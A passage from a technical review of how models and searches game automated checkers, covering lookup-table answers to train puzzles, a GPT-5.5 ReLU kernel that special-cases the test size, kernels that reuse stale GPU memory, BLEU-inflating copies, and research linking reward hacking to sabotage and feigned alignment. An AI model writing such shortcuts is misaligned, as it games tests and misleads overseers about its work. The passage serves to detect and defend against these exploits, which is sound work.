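Helff and colleagues provide the fullest evidence that training can produce lookup tables. In their tasks about trains, some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a rule such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The tasks come from a benchmark of 1,000 problems at 20 levels of difficulty.

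GPT-5 also wrote a version of the list disguised as a rule, "a train is eastbound if it has one of these cars", which identified the specific cars by name. A checker that compares only the labels accepts both the list and the rule.

The renaming test exposes both versions because it renames the cars as well as the trains, without changing their properties. Helff and colleagues count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original problem but fails on the renamed copy. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden.

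The models trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. GPT-5-mini produced 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, there were 40 shortcuts on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano produced about three quarters of the total, but the pattern holds without it, with 4 shortcuts on the easier levels and 128 on the harder ones in the table of results.

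The shortcuts would have turned the ranking of the models upside down. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, adding the shortcuts to the genuine solutions gives the score that a label-only checker would have reported:

| Model | Genuine rules | Shortcuts | Score from labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

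Cheating increased with difficulty here, whereas Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on tasks that were easier in their original form. The two settings differ in how much effort cheating takes. Listing trains takes no more effort on a hard problem than on an easy one, while finding a rule gets much harder. In a large piece of software, the model may need to understand the code before it can cheat.

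RLVR does not fully explain the differences between models. The RLVR-trained OLMo-3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters produced no shortcuts, and neither did GPT-5-mini at low effort. OLMo-3.1, a version with more RLVR training, produced 13. Helff and colleagues had to presume the training method for the OpenAI models because the company doesn't publish it.

Their training experiment is stronger evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the train tasks for about 500 steps. The label-only checker rewarded one copy, and a checker that renamed the trains first rewarded the other. For the first copy, the two checkers' scores rose together until about step 250. After that, the label-only score kept rising while the score on renamed trains levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the copy trained with renaming, the gap stayed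 near zero. Since nothing else differed, the checker explains the shortcuts. But this is one pair of runs with a small model, and all the results come from one domain, so they don't show how often RLVR has this effect in mathematics or ordinary programming.

Renaming catches only tables that refer to names. A model could instead describe each eastbound train by all its properties, for example "three cars, the first short and red, the second long and blue". If no two trains are alike, a list of such descriptions is a lookup table that still works after any renaming. Catching it requires testing the rule on new trains or limiting its length.

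### Does the habit spread?

Degenerate solutions can have wider effects only when a language model writes the programs and training changes the model. An evolved formula that returns the mean does nothing else. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic that were open to those cheats. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to feign agreement with its developers' aims, cooperate with malicious requests and sabotage code meant for safety research. When the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider effect disappeared.

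That last result suggests that the spread depends on whether the model treats the shortcut as wrongdoing. The cheats in that experiment mostly interfered with the test run, such as by ending the program before any test could fail. A list of trains is a much less obvious violation, and Helff and colleagues didn't test whether their model behaved worse elsewhere, so it is unknown whether memorising answers has the same effect.

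Other work has found that mild cheating can lead to more serious cheating. According to Zhong and colleagues, Denison and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on simple tasks that were easy to game went on to game more complex ones, sometimes by modifying their own reward function. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after fine-tuning on examples of reward hacking that did minor harm, models successfully hacked 78% of tasks where hacking did serious harm, up from 28%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the models may largely have learned to repeat a format.

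*Why do models task game* finds that models which cheat more on long coding tasks also tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. A general tendency to bluff would produce this correlation, but so would differences in what the developers cared about, and comparing finished models can't settle which explanation is right. The post calls this evidence weak. Its experiments with DeepSeek v4 Pro also count against a fixed habit, because the model's cheating depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success.

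## Identity functions and copied inputs

An identity function's output changes whenever its input does, so checks for constant outputs don't catch it. Returning the input scores well when the correct answer is close to the input, or when the task leaves the test inputs unchanged. Similarly, some kernels score well by taking the answer from the reference program instead of computing it.

### Grids that barely change

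In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Many rules change only a few cells, for example by filling a hole in a shape. Under these rules, copying the new grid unchanged gets most cells right.

*Grid-Bench* (2026) measured what copying earns on a related task, in which language models predict what a grid world will look like after a number of steps. It compared their answers with the starting grid and with a grid of zeros. These are the shares of cells each got right on the instances where GPT-5.6 Sol gave a valid answer:

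| Steps | Starting grid | All zeros | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.0% | 48.5% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 56.6% | 48.6% | 93.1% |
| 64 | 51.0% | 48.8% | 81.6% |

Neither trivial answer matched the whole grid on any of the benchmark's 960 main instances. The gap matters most for weak models. MiniMax M2.5 got 52.4% of cells right, but copying the input got 50.9% on the same 137 instances, and the model did better than copying on only 64 of them.

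ARC's official scoring avoids this problem because, as *Tackling the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) with Object-centric Models* (2023) explains, a prediction counts only if it exactly matches the expected grid on every test example. Copying is then just another kind of wrong answer, and not a very common one. *H-ARC* (2024) found that copies of the test input made up 7.0% of people's wrong answers on the training tasks and 5.4% on the evaluation tasks. For two solvers based on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, copies of any grid in the puzzle made up only 3.5% and 1.6% of wrong answers.

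Researchers still report cell accuracy, which is easy to misread. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) cites a small model, Mini-ARC, that got 95.3% of cells right but solved only 41.2% of grids, and takes this as a clear sign that the model had mastered local patterns. Some of the correct cells may be ones that never change, and we can't tell how many without knowing what copying the input would score. The errors must also be concentrated in certain grids, because if each cell independently had a 4.7% chance of being wrong, a grid of 100 cells would be entirely right less than 1% of the time.

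Exact matching gives a search no partial credit to guide it, and it can also reject correct answers because of their formatting. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applied the ARC rule to language models, and the rule rejected some correct grids because the models had put brackets around the rows or separated them with commas. Accepting more formats fixes this, but someone has to decide which ones.

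### Scoring only the changed cells

A metric can still give partial credit if it counts only the cells that matter. *Solving ARC visual analogies with neural embeddings and vector arithmetic* (2023) reports that large, mostly black grids inflated its cell accuracy, because the solver predicted the background correctly and got the few coloured cells wrong. It therefore also reports accuracy without the black cells, which was lower. Excluding black cells removes the credit for an all-black grid but does much less to discourage copying, since a copied grid still has the right colour in every coloured cell that stays the same.

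To give copying no credit, the score has to leave out every cell that should stay the same. That creates a different loophole. Suppose a grid has 100 cells, none of them red, and the rule turns five of them red. A program that paints the whole grid red gets all five right. The score therefore has to count wrong changes too, for example with

score = 2h / (2h + w + m)

where h is the number of correct changes, w the number of wrong changes and m the number of missed ones.

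| Program | All cells | Changed cells only | Score with wrong changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies the grid | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| paints everything red | 5% | 100% | 9.5% |
| turns four of the five red | 99% | 80% | 89% |

The last column ranks the three programs sensibly, although the formula doesn't always work. If the correct answer is to change nothing, a copy scores 0/0. ARC also allows the output grid to differ in size from the input, and then it is unclear which cells count as unchanged.

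### Repairs that return the faulty code

Most bugs can be fixed with a small edit, so a faulty program looks much like the repaired one. Researchers often measure this similarity with BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation. The score is the geometric mean of four shares, which are the proportions of the output's single tokens (words and symbols) and of its two-, three- and four-token runs that also occur in the reference.

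A faulty 20-token program with one wrong token in the middle and no repeated tokens shares 19 of 20 single tokens, 17 of 19 pairs, 15 of 18 triples and 13 of 17 runs of four with the repaired program. The geometric mean of these fractions is 0.86, or 86 on the usual scale of 100. A 100-token program with the same bug scores 97. Copying the faulty program therefore scores higher when the program is longer, although the bug is just as serious.

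Measurements in *GraphCodeBERT* (2020), which introduced a model of that name, show the same effect:

| Method | BLEU, short functions | BLEU, longer functions | Exact repairs, short functions | Exact repairs, longer functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return the faulty code | 78.06 | 90.91 | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 76.76 | 72.08 | 10.0% | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 89.25 | 14.7% | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 91.07 | 16.4% | 5.2% |
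| GraphCodeBERT | 80.02 | 91.31 | 17.3% | 9.1% |

On short functions, copying the input scores higher on BLEU than CodeBERT, which repaired about one function in six. Copying also scored higher than a trained model in *Program Repair with Minimal Edits Using CodeT5* (2023), by 90.80 to 88.67. Its advantage shrinks when edits are larger. On code that programmers revised after review, *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022) reports 58.75 for copying and 77.03 for a standard model, T5.

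All these papers deliberately used copying as a baseline. They show that the score is vulnerable to copying, but they don't show that trained repair systems often learn to copy. Reporting only BLEU can't rule out that a system does so. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (2025) found that none of the articles it surveyed included a no-change baseline, so it could conclude little from their BLEU scores for code revision except that most fell between 70 and 80.

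*CodeXGLUE* (2021), a collection of coding benchmarks, uses exact match as its overall measure for repair. Copying scores zero, but so does a correct repair worded differently from the reference. This can make a clear improvement look like a decline, as Bunel and colleagues (2018) show in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. They trained a network to write programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Rewarding correct behaviour raised the share of tasks where the network's first guess worked from 71.9% to 77.1%, while the share that exactly matched the reference program fell from 39.9% to 32.2%.

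Running the repaired program on tests avoids both problems, but it still accepts a stored solution that ignores the user's code. The CodeT5 paper also tried a baseline that retrieves a correct program from its training data. This baseline passed the tests every time, but its average edit distance was 37.5, compared with 10.8 for the human corrections, because it sometimes replaced the user's program with a completely different one. Someone who wants their own code repaired therefore needs both tests, which reject a copy of the faulty code, and edit distance, which detects a stored solution.

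### Forecasts that repeat the last value

A forecast that repeats the last value is an identity function on the most recent observation. As shown earlier, it beats predicting the mean once the correlation between successive values exceeds one half, and it looks like a good forecast when that correlation is high.

Scoring the predicted change instead of the predicted value stops the identity function from looking accurate. Repeating the last value means predicting a change of 0 every time, which explains none of the variance in the changes. The identity function is then in effect a constant program, so the checks for constants apply to it.

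For some time series, the best forecast is to repeat the last value. If each change is random, averages zero and is independent of everything before it, no forecast has a lower expected squared error. In that case, a rule against repeating the last value would force the search to add noise. Changes are also harder to measure than values, because each one combines the errors of two measurements.

### The ReLU kernel

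The best-documented identity function in kernel writing is GPT-5.5's answer to a KernelBench task that applies ReLU to a 4,096 by 393,216 array. The benchmark's inputs lie between 0 and 1, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The kernel returns the array untouched if it has exactly those dimensions, and otherwise computes ReLU. Zhang and colleagues recorded a 374-fold speedup, the highest in their evaluation.

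A 374-fold speedup should raise suspicion. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends comparing a kernel's time with the least time the hardware would need. The array holds 1.6 billion four-byte numbers, so reading it and writing a result of the same size moves 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU that Zhang and colleagues used can move 4.8 terabytes per second, so this takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A working kernel could be 374 times as fast as PyTorch only if PyTorch took a full second, but Scaling Intelligence Lab timed its enlarged ReLU task at about 7 milliseconds on a GPU with slower memory.

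Testing the kernel on arrays of other sizes doesn't expose the shortcut, because those arrays never reach it:

| Array size | Values | Code that runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| as in the task | 0 to 1 | returns the input | pass |
| different | 0 to 1 | genuine ReLU | pass |
| different | −1 to 0 | genuine ReLU | pass |
| as in the task | −1 to 0 | returns the input | fail |

The test has to change the signs of the inputs but keep their original size, because even negative values don't reveal the error if the size changes too. When Zhang and colleagues ran this test as one of four input variations, the largest error was 1.0, because the kernel returned numbers close to −1 where the answer was 0.

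Zhang and colleagues call the shortcut deliberate because the kernel singles out the test configuration and includes a fallback for everything else. The size check certainly wasn't an accident, but a model might write the same check if it treated the input-generating code in the prompt as a guarantee that arrays would have that size, though the kernel is wrong either way.

Flipping the signs of the inputs does not always expose an identity function. Hardtanh, another common activation function, limits every number to the range from −1 to 1, so it leaves inputs between 0 and 1 and their negatives unchanged. Distinguishing it from an identity function takes larger numbers, such as the same inputs multiplied by 3. The test author therefore has to know where each operation starts to change its input.

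Another option is to require the output to occupy its own memory. An identity kernel would then have to copy the array, which moves as much data as computing a ReLU, so it would save almost no time. It would still pass tests on non-negative inputs, but a search that rewards speed would barely favour it. The rule would also slow some legitimate operations, such as reshaping an array, which are fast because they return the same memory under a new description.

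### Taking the answer from the reference

Some kernels reuse the program they are supposed to replace. In early experiments with small models, Baronio and colleagues often saw answers that copied the PyTorch reference, inherited its code, or wrapped a broken kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. Unlike an identity function, such a program gives the right output for every input, so no choice of test values can expose it. The checker has to examine the code or record what runs.

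Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's neural-network operators or contained the Python keywords for handling errors or leaving a class empty. This text filter is easy to apply but crude, because all of these keywords have legitimate uses. The ban on operators also rules out a sensible way to split the work between custom code and the library. On chains of operations, their model had rewritten only simple steps such as ReLU and left the convolution to PyTorch. That defeats the purpose of a kernel-writing exercise, but an engineer short of time might well do the same, since PyTorch's convolution is hard to beat.

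Zhang and colleagues allow delegation but remove its speed advantage. Recent GPUs have a mode called TF32 that multiplies 32-bit matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and a single PyTorch setting turns it on. The standard baseline leaves it off, so a kernel could turn it on, call the same library as PyTorch and appear to be much faster. With TF32 on for both the kernel and the baseline, GPT-5.5's average speedup on chains of operations fell from 1.67 to 0.88. This is enough for a ranking by speed but not for training, where a copy of the reference at normal speed still gets more reward than a failed kernel.

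An empty kernel can also pass. When a program finishes with a block of GPU memory, the system may give the same block to the next program without erasing it. Baronio and colleagues found that KernelBench ran the reference first and that the candidate's output could be placed in memory that still held the reference's result. A kernel that wrote nothing would then appear correct, as would one that computed only half of the output. The output of such a kernel depends on what ran before it, so the kernel isn't an identity function or any other function of its input.

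Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the candidate before the reference. This adds no overhead and doesn't affect kernels that compute their own outputs. Outputs from an earlier trial could still be in memory, but they were computed from different random inputs, so a kernel that returns them should fail unless the task's answer hardly varies. Filling the output memory with an impossible value before each run would cover that case too, but it requires one extra write outside the timed part of the test.

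### Programs that do nothing in training data

Identity functions can also enter a system through its training examples. Random programs in a small language often leave their input unchanged. In Karel, for instance, a left turn followed by a right turn leaves the robot as it was, and so do four left turns. All such programs produce the same examples, with output equal to input, so a network trained on them cannot infer which program it should predict.

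Bunel and colleagues therefore kept only random programs with a visible effect on the world, and removed those with actions that cancel out. Each remaining program came with six pairs of grids, five to show the network and one to test its answer. *Hierarchical Programmatic Reinforcement Learning via Learning to Compose Programs* (2023) similarly filtered a later set of a million Karel programs, discarding any that ended in the state where they began. That rule also discards programs that make the robot walk to the far wall and back, which a patrol task may require.

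Even after training on clean data, the network still put useless steps in its own programs. Bunel and colleagues found that, after one form of reinforcement learning, its top guesses were mostly the same program with different useless turns added. The first guess was correct more often, up from 71.9% to 75.7%, but the chance that any of the top 50 was correct fell from 86.4% to 83.5% because many were duplicates. Rewarding varied guesses and penalising long running times brought the top-50 figure back up to 85.4%.

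Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019), in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*, filter the examples instead of the programs. For programs that manipulate lists of numbers, they use a constraint solver to find inputs that differ from their outputs. No two examples may have the same output either, which rules out constants. Both conditions apply only where the program can satisfy them. They make each example more informative but remove some that a user might well supply. For example, a sorting program should leave a sorted list unchanged, but a network trained only on lists that change gets no examples of this.

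The problem is harder in self-play, because there is no intended program to compare with. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a language model writes small programs, generates puzzles about them and is trained on solving those puzzles. To make the puzzles harder over time, the researchers sometimes asked for a new program f built on one to three earlier ones, and rejected any that didn't use them all. The model often wrote an f that just returned the result of an earlier program g, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). This passes the filter because f uses g, but the puzzle is no harder than before.

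The researchers didn't block this behaviour. The composite programs had brought no significant gain, so the researchers gave the idea low priority. They suggest that future work could run the code and penalise any program for which f(g(x)) equals g(x). That would stop the exact shortcut, but a program could still satisfy the rule by adding 1 to the result, which would make the puzzle hardly any harder. The rule could also penalise a useful program because of the input it was tested on, such as a sorting step that receives an already sorted list. Running each program on several inputs, and rejecting it only if it changes none of them, would prevent most of these mistakes and take only a little more computing time.

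### When no change is correct

As with constants, checking outputs against a reference implementation makes a separate rule against identity functions unnecessary, provided at least one test has a correct answer that differs from its input by more than the tolerance. The ReLU task had no negative inputs, so an identity function would pass its tests. It needed a negative input, not a ban on returning the input, which would have rejected correct outputs because ReLU leaves non-negative numbers unchanged.

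Program repair tools should be able to return their input unchanged, because people also run them on code that is already correct. A ban on copying is most tempting in program repair because every test program normally contains a bug, but a system trained only on faulty programs may learn to edit everything. If correct programs are added to the benchmark and make up a tenth of the tests, a system that always copies its input scores 10% even under exact match. Reporting results separately for correct and faulty programs solves this. Copying then gets every correct program right and repairs none of the faulty ones, while a tool that edits everything does badly on the correct programs however many bugs it fixes.

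## Varied input distributions

A test can separate two programs only on an input where their outputs differ. Suppose a wrong program differs from the correct one, by more than the tolerance, on a share e of the inputs that a checker draws. One random test misses the difference with probability 1 − e, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − e)^n. To catch the difference with confidence 1 − d, the checker therefore needs

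n = ln(1/d) / −ln(1 − e) ≈ ln(1/d) / e

tests, where the approximation works for small e. If e = 0.01 and d = 0.05, ln(1/d) is about 3, so the checker needs about 300 tests. If e = 0, every test misses the difference, however many there are. This is how the identity function passes for absolute value when no test input is negative. Catching it takes a different input distribution, one whose support (the set of inputs it can produce) includes negative numbers.

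By this formula, KernelBench's five tests give 95% confidence only if e is at least 0.45. However, a single test input can hold millions of numbers. If each number exposes an error with probability q, an array of N numbers exposes it with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. For a million numbers and q = 1/100,000, that is 99.995%. This may be why the kernels that Ouyang and colleagues ran 100 times were right either every time or never. The first test catches most errors that are even slightly common. The remaining errors depend on sizes or values that the checker never draws, or on rare coincidences.

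A faulty softmax from Sarkar shows how much e depends on the distribution. The kernel processes each row in a block and must fill any spare places with −∞, which adds nothing to the sum because exp(−∞) = 0. The faulty version fills them with 0, so each adds exp(0) = 1 to the sum. For a row of three zeros in a block of four, it would return 1/4 for each number instead of 1/3. It failed 13 of 30 tests at random sizes and 6 of 10 at deliberately awkward sizes, but passed all 10 at regular sizes such as 256, where the row fills the block.

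Extreme inputs can catch more bugs but also flag correct programs as faulty. Sarkar (2026), in *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs*, compared seven ways of choosing inputs on ten faulty and 16 correct kernels. Inputs with awkward sizes gave a detection rate of 78% with no false alarms. Extreme values raised detection to 99% but also flagged 94% of the correct kernels. Those values included infinities and NaN ("not a number", the result of undefined operations), and the checker treated NaN in the output as an error even where it was the right answer. Sarkar planted the bugs, so these figures don't show how common such bugs are in real code.

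Any random test can miss a bug that depends on a rare coincidence. Suppose a kernel fails only when two particular inputs are exactly equal, and each can take 2^24 values. A random test then has about a 1 in 17 million chance of exposing the bug, and a 95% chance of finding it takes about 50 million tests. Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, avoid sampling by checking one output position for all possible inputs, instead of all positions for one input. Their tool found errors in 600 of 6,988 AI-written kernels that had all passed comparison on random inputs.

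### Training on one distribution

The same limit applies to the data used to train a network to write programs. If two ways of reading the examples lead to the same program on all the training data, the data provides no basis for preferring the one that also works elsewhere.

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, tested this on the robot language Karel. They rebuilt the network of Bunel and colleagues, which writes a program from five pairs of grids. It solved 73.5% of the original test tasks. They then drew new grids for the same test programs, evenly varying the grid size, the share of walls, the share of cells with markers and the number of markers per cell over their ranges. Accuracy fell to 27.9%.

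Some narrower distributions were much worse. These are the results on grids with walls in 25% of cells and markers in 65%:

| Markers in each marked cell | Trained on original grids | Trained on evened-out grids |
|---|---|---|
| usually 1 or 2 | 21.1% | 63.3% |
| 1 to 9, equally often | 3.0% | 63.7% |
| usually 8 or 9 | 0.1% | 62.8% |

A Karel program can test whether a cell contains markers but not how many, so the exact count should matter little. The network had apparently learned to rely on the marker counts in its training data.

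The training programs also had gaps, because each contained at least two actions and at least one forward move. When Shin and colleagues tested the network on programs made only of actions, with no loops or conditions, it solved 16% of those with one action and 73% of those with eight, although the shorter ones should be easier. It had solved 99% of the action-only programs in the original test set. Rules that clean up training data, such as those that remove identity functions, can therefore leave gaps in it.

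Their remedy is to list the features that matter and discard examples until each feature is evenly spread. The generator keeps a new example with probability

(p_min + ε) / (p + ε)

where p is how often the example's feature value has come up so far, p_min is the same figure for the rarest value, and ε is a small number. Suppose 80% of grids have few markers and 20% have many. With ε = 0, the generator keeps every grid with many markers and a quarter of the others, which leaves equal numbers of each. If one value is extremely rare, this would discard almost everything, and a larger ε saves time at the cost of a less even result.

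The remedy worked well on the artificial test sets, as the right-hand column shows, but not clearly on problems that people had written. Of 36 exercises from programming courses, the network trained on evened-out grids solved 7 and the original network solved 4. When Shin and colleagues also varied the number of examples shown during training, the scores rose to 11 and 12 respectively. Training with fewer examples helped much more than evening out the grids because the exercises often came with a single pair of grids, and those grids resembled the original training data.

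The size of the original failure is also uncertain. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, rebuilt the twelve narrow test sets from the published description. The original network averaged 29.6% on their version, compared with 10.7% on Shin and colleagues'. Training on evened-out grids still raised the average to 62.5%, but accuracy on the original test set was 60.7% instead of 73.4%.

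### Letting a search choose the examples

A person has to choose which features to even out, and the method does nothing for features they leave out. Clymo and colleagues gave part of this choice to their constraint solver. In their strictest method, each new example must make at least one line of the program behave in a way that no earlier example did, for instance by changing the length of a list or its largest number.

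They then searched for programs that were at most as long as the intended one and fit all the examples but computed something else. For example, if the largest number happens to be third in each of five random lists, "return the largest" and "return the third" give the same outputs. Such programs existed for 15% of the example sets made by uniform sampling from a safe range of inputs and for 4% of those made by the strictest method. Most were shorter than the intended program, so a search in order of length would have found them first.

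The benefit for trained networks was smaller. Every network did best on examples generated in the same way as its training data. Across all four kinds of test data, the strictest method scored only 2.4% higher than random sampling that favours small numbers, which takes much less computation.

Suh and Timen instead search for the distributions on which a network fails. For list programs, they describe a distribution by four numbers: the smallest and largest integer and the shortest and longest list. An evolutionary search scores each distribution by the share of 100 sample problems that the network gets wrong, keeps the hardest distributions and varies them. The network then trains on problems from the hardest distribution found, and the cycle repeats 20 times. The table gives the share of five-line programs that networks solved after training on four kinds of data:

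| Test data | Safe range | Evened-out features | Small numbers favoured | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe range | 94.6% | 95.4% | 51.8% | 94.0% |
| small numbers favoured | 18.8% | 21.8% | 97.4% | 89.0% |
| integers from 1 to 10 | 60.4% | 62.0% | 44.0% | 70.0% |
| hardest distribution found for each network | 6% | 9% | 51% | 81% |

The first two columns would look excellent if tested only on the safe range. Training on the evolved data gave only slightly lower scores there and much higher scores elsewhere. But 81% can't be that network's true worst case, since it scored 70% on integers from 1 to 10. The search can find only what its four numbers describe. The comparison also puts evened-out features at a disadvantage. Many list programs accept only certain inputs, so Suh and Timen could make the features only slightly more even. In Karel, where every grid is a valid input, the two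 methods tied.

Work on language models has found similar limits. In *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?*, Li and Ellis (2024) found that the pretrained models of the time were poor at inferring programs from examples. Fine-tuning helped a great deal, as long as the test problems resembled the fine-tuning data. In 2026, Voigt and colleagues measured the trade-off on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, which they trained from scratch on a million arithmetic programs. A network trained on programs with varied behaviour solved 30.5% of test problems chosen the same way, but about 10% of those chosen for varied structure or for a mix of both. A network trained on the mix solved about 19% of each of the three test sets. These networks had at most eight layers and wrote their answers without reasoning steps, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models.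 The method is also hard to apply to current models because it requires knowing what was in their training data.

### Four distributions for checking kernels

Zhang and colleagues apply the principle to the checker. Their protocol, KernelBench-Verified, works as follows:

1. Draw the standard inputs, which lie between 0 and 1.
2. Make four versions by multiplying every floating-point array by 1, 3, 0.01 and −1. Integers, single-number parameters and array sizes stay the same.
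3. Run the reference on each version, and drop any version on which it crashes or returns infinity or NaN. This removed 2 of 1,000.
4. Run the kernel on the remaining versions and compare the outputs, with both tolerances at 0.001 for 32-bit numbers.
5. Reject the kernel if it fails on any version. Otherwise, time it on the standard inputs only.

Tripled inputs are meant to expose overflow and accumulated rounding errors, inputs near zero to expose underflow and division by tiny numbers, and negated inputs to expose code that works only for positive numbers. For the ReLU kernel that returns its input, e is 0 on the standard inputs and 1 on the negated ones, so a single negated test catches an error that no number of standard tests would. The renaming test for the train puzzles works the same way, by changing names that the original check kept fixed.

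Negating the inputs exposed the most failures for every model and at every level. About 30% of those failures also appeared on the tripled or shrunken inputs.

The four versions can still miss errors because each array of random numbers is entirely positive or entirely negative. Consider a kernel for absolute value that checks only the first number, then returns the array unchanged if that number is positive and flips every sign if it is negative. It would pass all four tests and fail on almost any array with mixed signs. Scaling Intelligence Lab offers an optional generator that draws from five distributions: normal, uniform between −1 and 1, Laplace, exponential and lognormal. The first three produce mixed signs, which would expose the error. If each test picks one of the five at random, the probability that five tests all miss the error is (2/5)^5, or about 1%. Running one test on each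 distribution would remove that risk without adding tests.

### Separating the tests from the baseline

GPT-5.5's fall from a 1.43-fold average speedup to 0.88 is not a measure of the new tests alone, because Zhang and colleagues introduced the faster TF32 baseline at the same time. They also counted how many of the 250 problems each change affected:

| Affected by | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All |
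|---|---|---|---|---|
| new tests only | 26 | 2 | 1 | 29 (11.6%) |
| faster baseline only | 16 | 32 | 5 | 53 (21.2%) |
| both | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 (2.4%) |
| neither | 58 | 61 | 43 | 162 (64.8%) |

The 11.6% figure is the share of problems for which at least one of seven models wrote a kernel that passed the standard check but failed a new one. The share of kernels that were wrong could be much lower. Some of the failures were unintentional numerical errors, such as the unstable variance formula, rather than shortcuts.

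The new tests reduced measured speedups mainly on single operations (level 1). There, they lowered GPT-5.5's average speedup from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster baseline lowered it further to 0.90. On level 2, the tests lowered the average only from 0.88 to 0.85, and the baseline caused nearly all of the drop. Much of the level-1 effect may come from very few kernels. The average is a geometric mean over about 100 problems, so the ReLU kernel's 374-fold speedup multiplies it by 374^(1/100), or about 1.06. Replacing that one kernel with an ordinary one would account for more than a third of the drop from 1.37 to 1.17.

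### Kernels that passed all four tests

Zhang and colleagues then audited the 453 kernels that passed the new tests and still beat the faster baseline. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read the code of every kernel and judged whether it did the required computation. Both models flagged six kernels. Zhang and colleagues cleared two of these, including the one with the loop bound of 64, and classed the other four (0.9% of the 453) as hacks.

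That figure understates how many wrong kernels passed. Claude alone flagged eight more, which Zhang and colleagues describe as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions whose outputs happened to stay within tolerance. If so, these are also false positives, and the total is at least 11 even without the most doubtful of the four. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly over the treatment of NaN and other edge cases. The audit also excluded kernels slower than PyTorch, which can be just as wrong.

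The clearest of the four errors is in Kimi K2.6's hinge loss, which uses the target for the row instead of the column. The loss is the average of 1 − prediction × target over the whole table, where targets are 1 or −1 and predictions lie between 0 and 1. In both the correct and the faulty version, each target multiplies 32,768 random predictions that average about 0.5, so the two results differ only by chance, typically by about 0.41/n for an n by n table. Here the difference is about 0.00001, well within the tolerance of about 0.002. In a 100 by 100 table, it would be about 0.004, and the check would often catch the error.

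The new tests could hardly expose this kernel's error. The predictions and targets are both floating-point arrays, so negating both leaves every product unchanged, and the negated test repeats the standard one. Tripling or shrinking the numbers leaves them just as random. A test needs predictions that are related to the targets to expose the error. If each prediction is 1 where its column's target is 1, and 0 elsewhere, the correct average is about 0.5, but the kernel returns about 1. The predictions of a model that had learned anything would be related to its targets, so the kernel could be badly wrong in real use.

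GPT-5.5's cumulative product kernel, which stops once the running product reaches zero, is a weaker case. Zhang and colleagues say that the product reaches zero on all four versions of the inputs, but this can't be right for the tripled ones. The logarithm of a random number between 0 and 3 averages ln 3 − 1, or about 0.1, so the product tends to grow until it overflows to infinity. The protocol dropped the tripled inputs for this task, but they wouldn't have exposed the kernel anyway, because it would hardly ever have stopped early.

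This kernel is wrong only when an infinity or NaN appears later in the row. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* includes a test that scatters such values through the input, but it would catch the error only if, in at least one row, the first such value comes after the product has reached zero. If a NaN comes earlier, the product becomes NaN and never reaches zero, so the kernel doesn't stop early.

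The other two are closer to approximations. Gemini 3 Flash had to scale a set of 32 vectors, each already of length 1, so that together they had length 1. It divided by √32 without measuring the total, which is correct unless some of the vectors are zero. If eight were zero, the outputs would be 13% too small, but random inputs never produced that case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started a recurrent network from zeros, where the reference starts from random numbers. After 512 steps, the effect of the starting point was within the tolerance, and the change made the code only 2% faster. I wouldn't call this one a hack, since the reference doesn't fix the starting values either.

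### Hiding the inputs from the model

Zhang and colleagues tried input-blind generation on the four problems with hacks. This method removes the input-generating code and all sizes and settings from KernelBench's prompt. The model receives only the reference program and a note on the form of each input, such as "batch size by sequence length by input size". The checker still uses the original inputs. None of the new kernels contained the earlier hacks.

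This result is promising, but the evidence is weak. It covers four problems, and Zhang and colleagues report no control in which they reran the original prompt. Models write different code each time, so some of the shortcuts, most likely the wrong axis in the hinge loss, might have disappeared anyway. Hiding the inputs also can't make a model forget a public benchmark it may have seen in training.

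The method also has drawbacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that fast kernels depend on knowing the sizes in advance, and the blind prompt omits them. Someone also has to write the notes by hand for each problem, which is why they didn't apply the method to all 250. A simpler version would keep the sizes in the prompt and remove only the line that shows how the values are drawn. The model could still write a loop with a bound of 64, but the prompt would no longer show that every input is positive.

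## Adversarial tests: counterexamples, fuzzing and competing test generators

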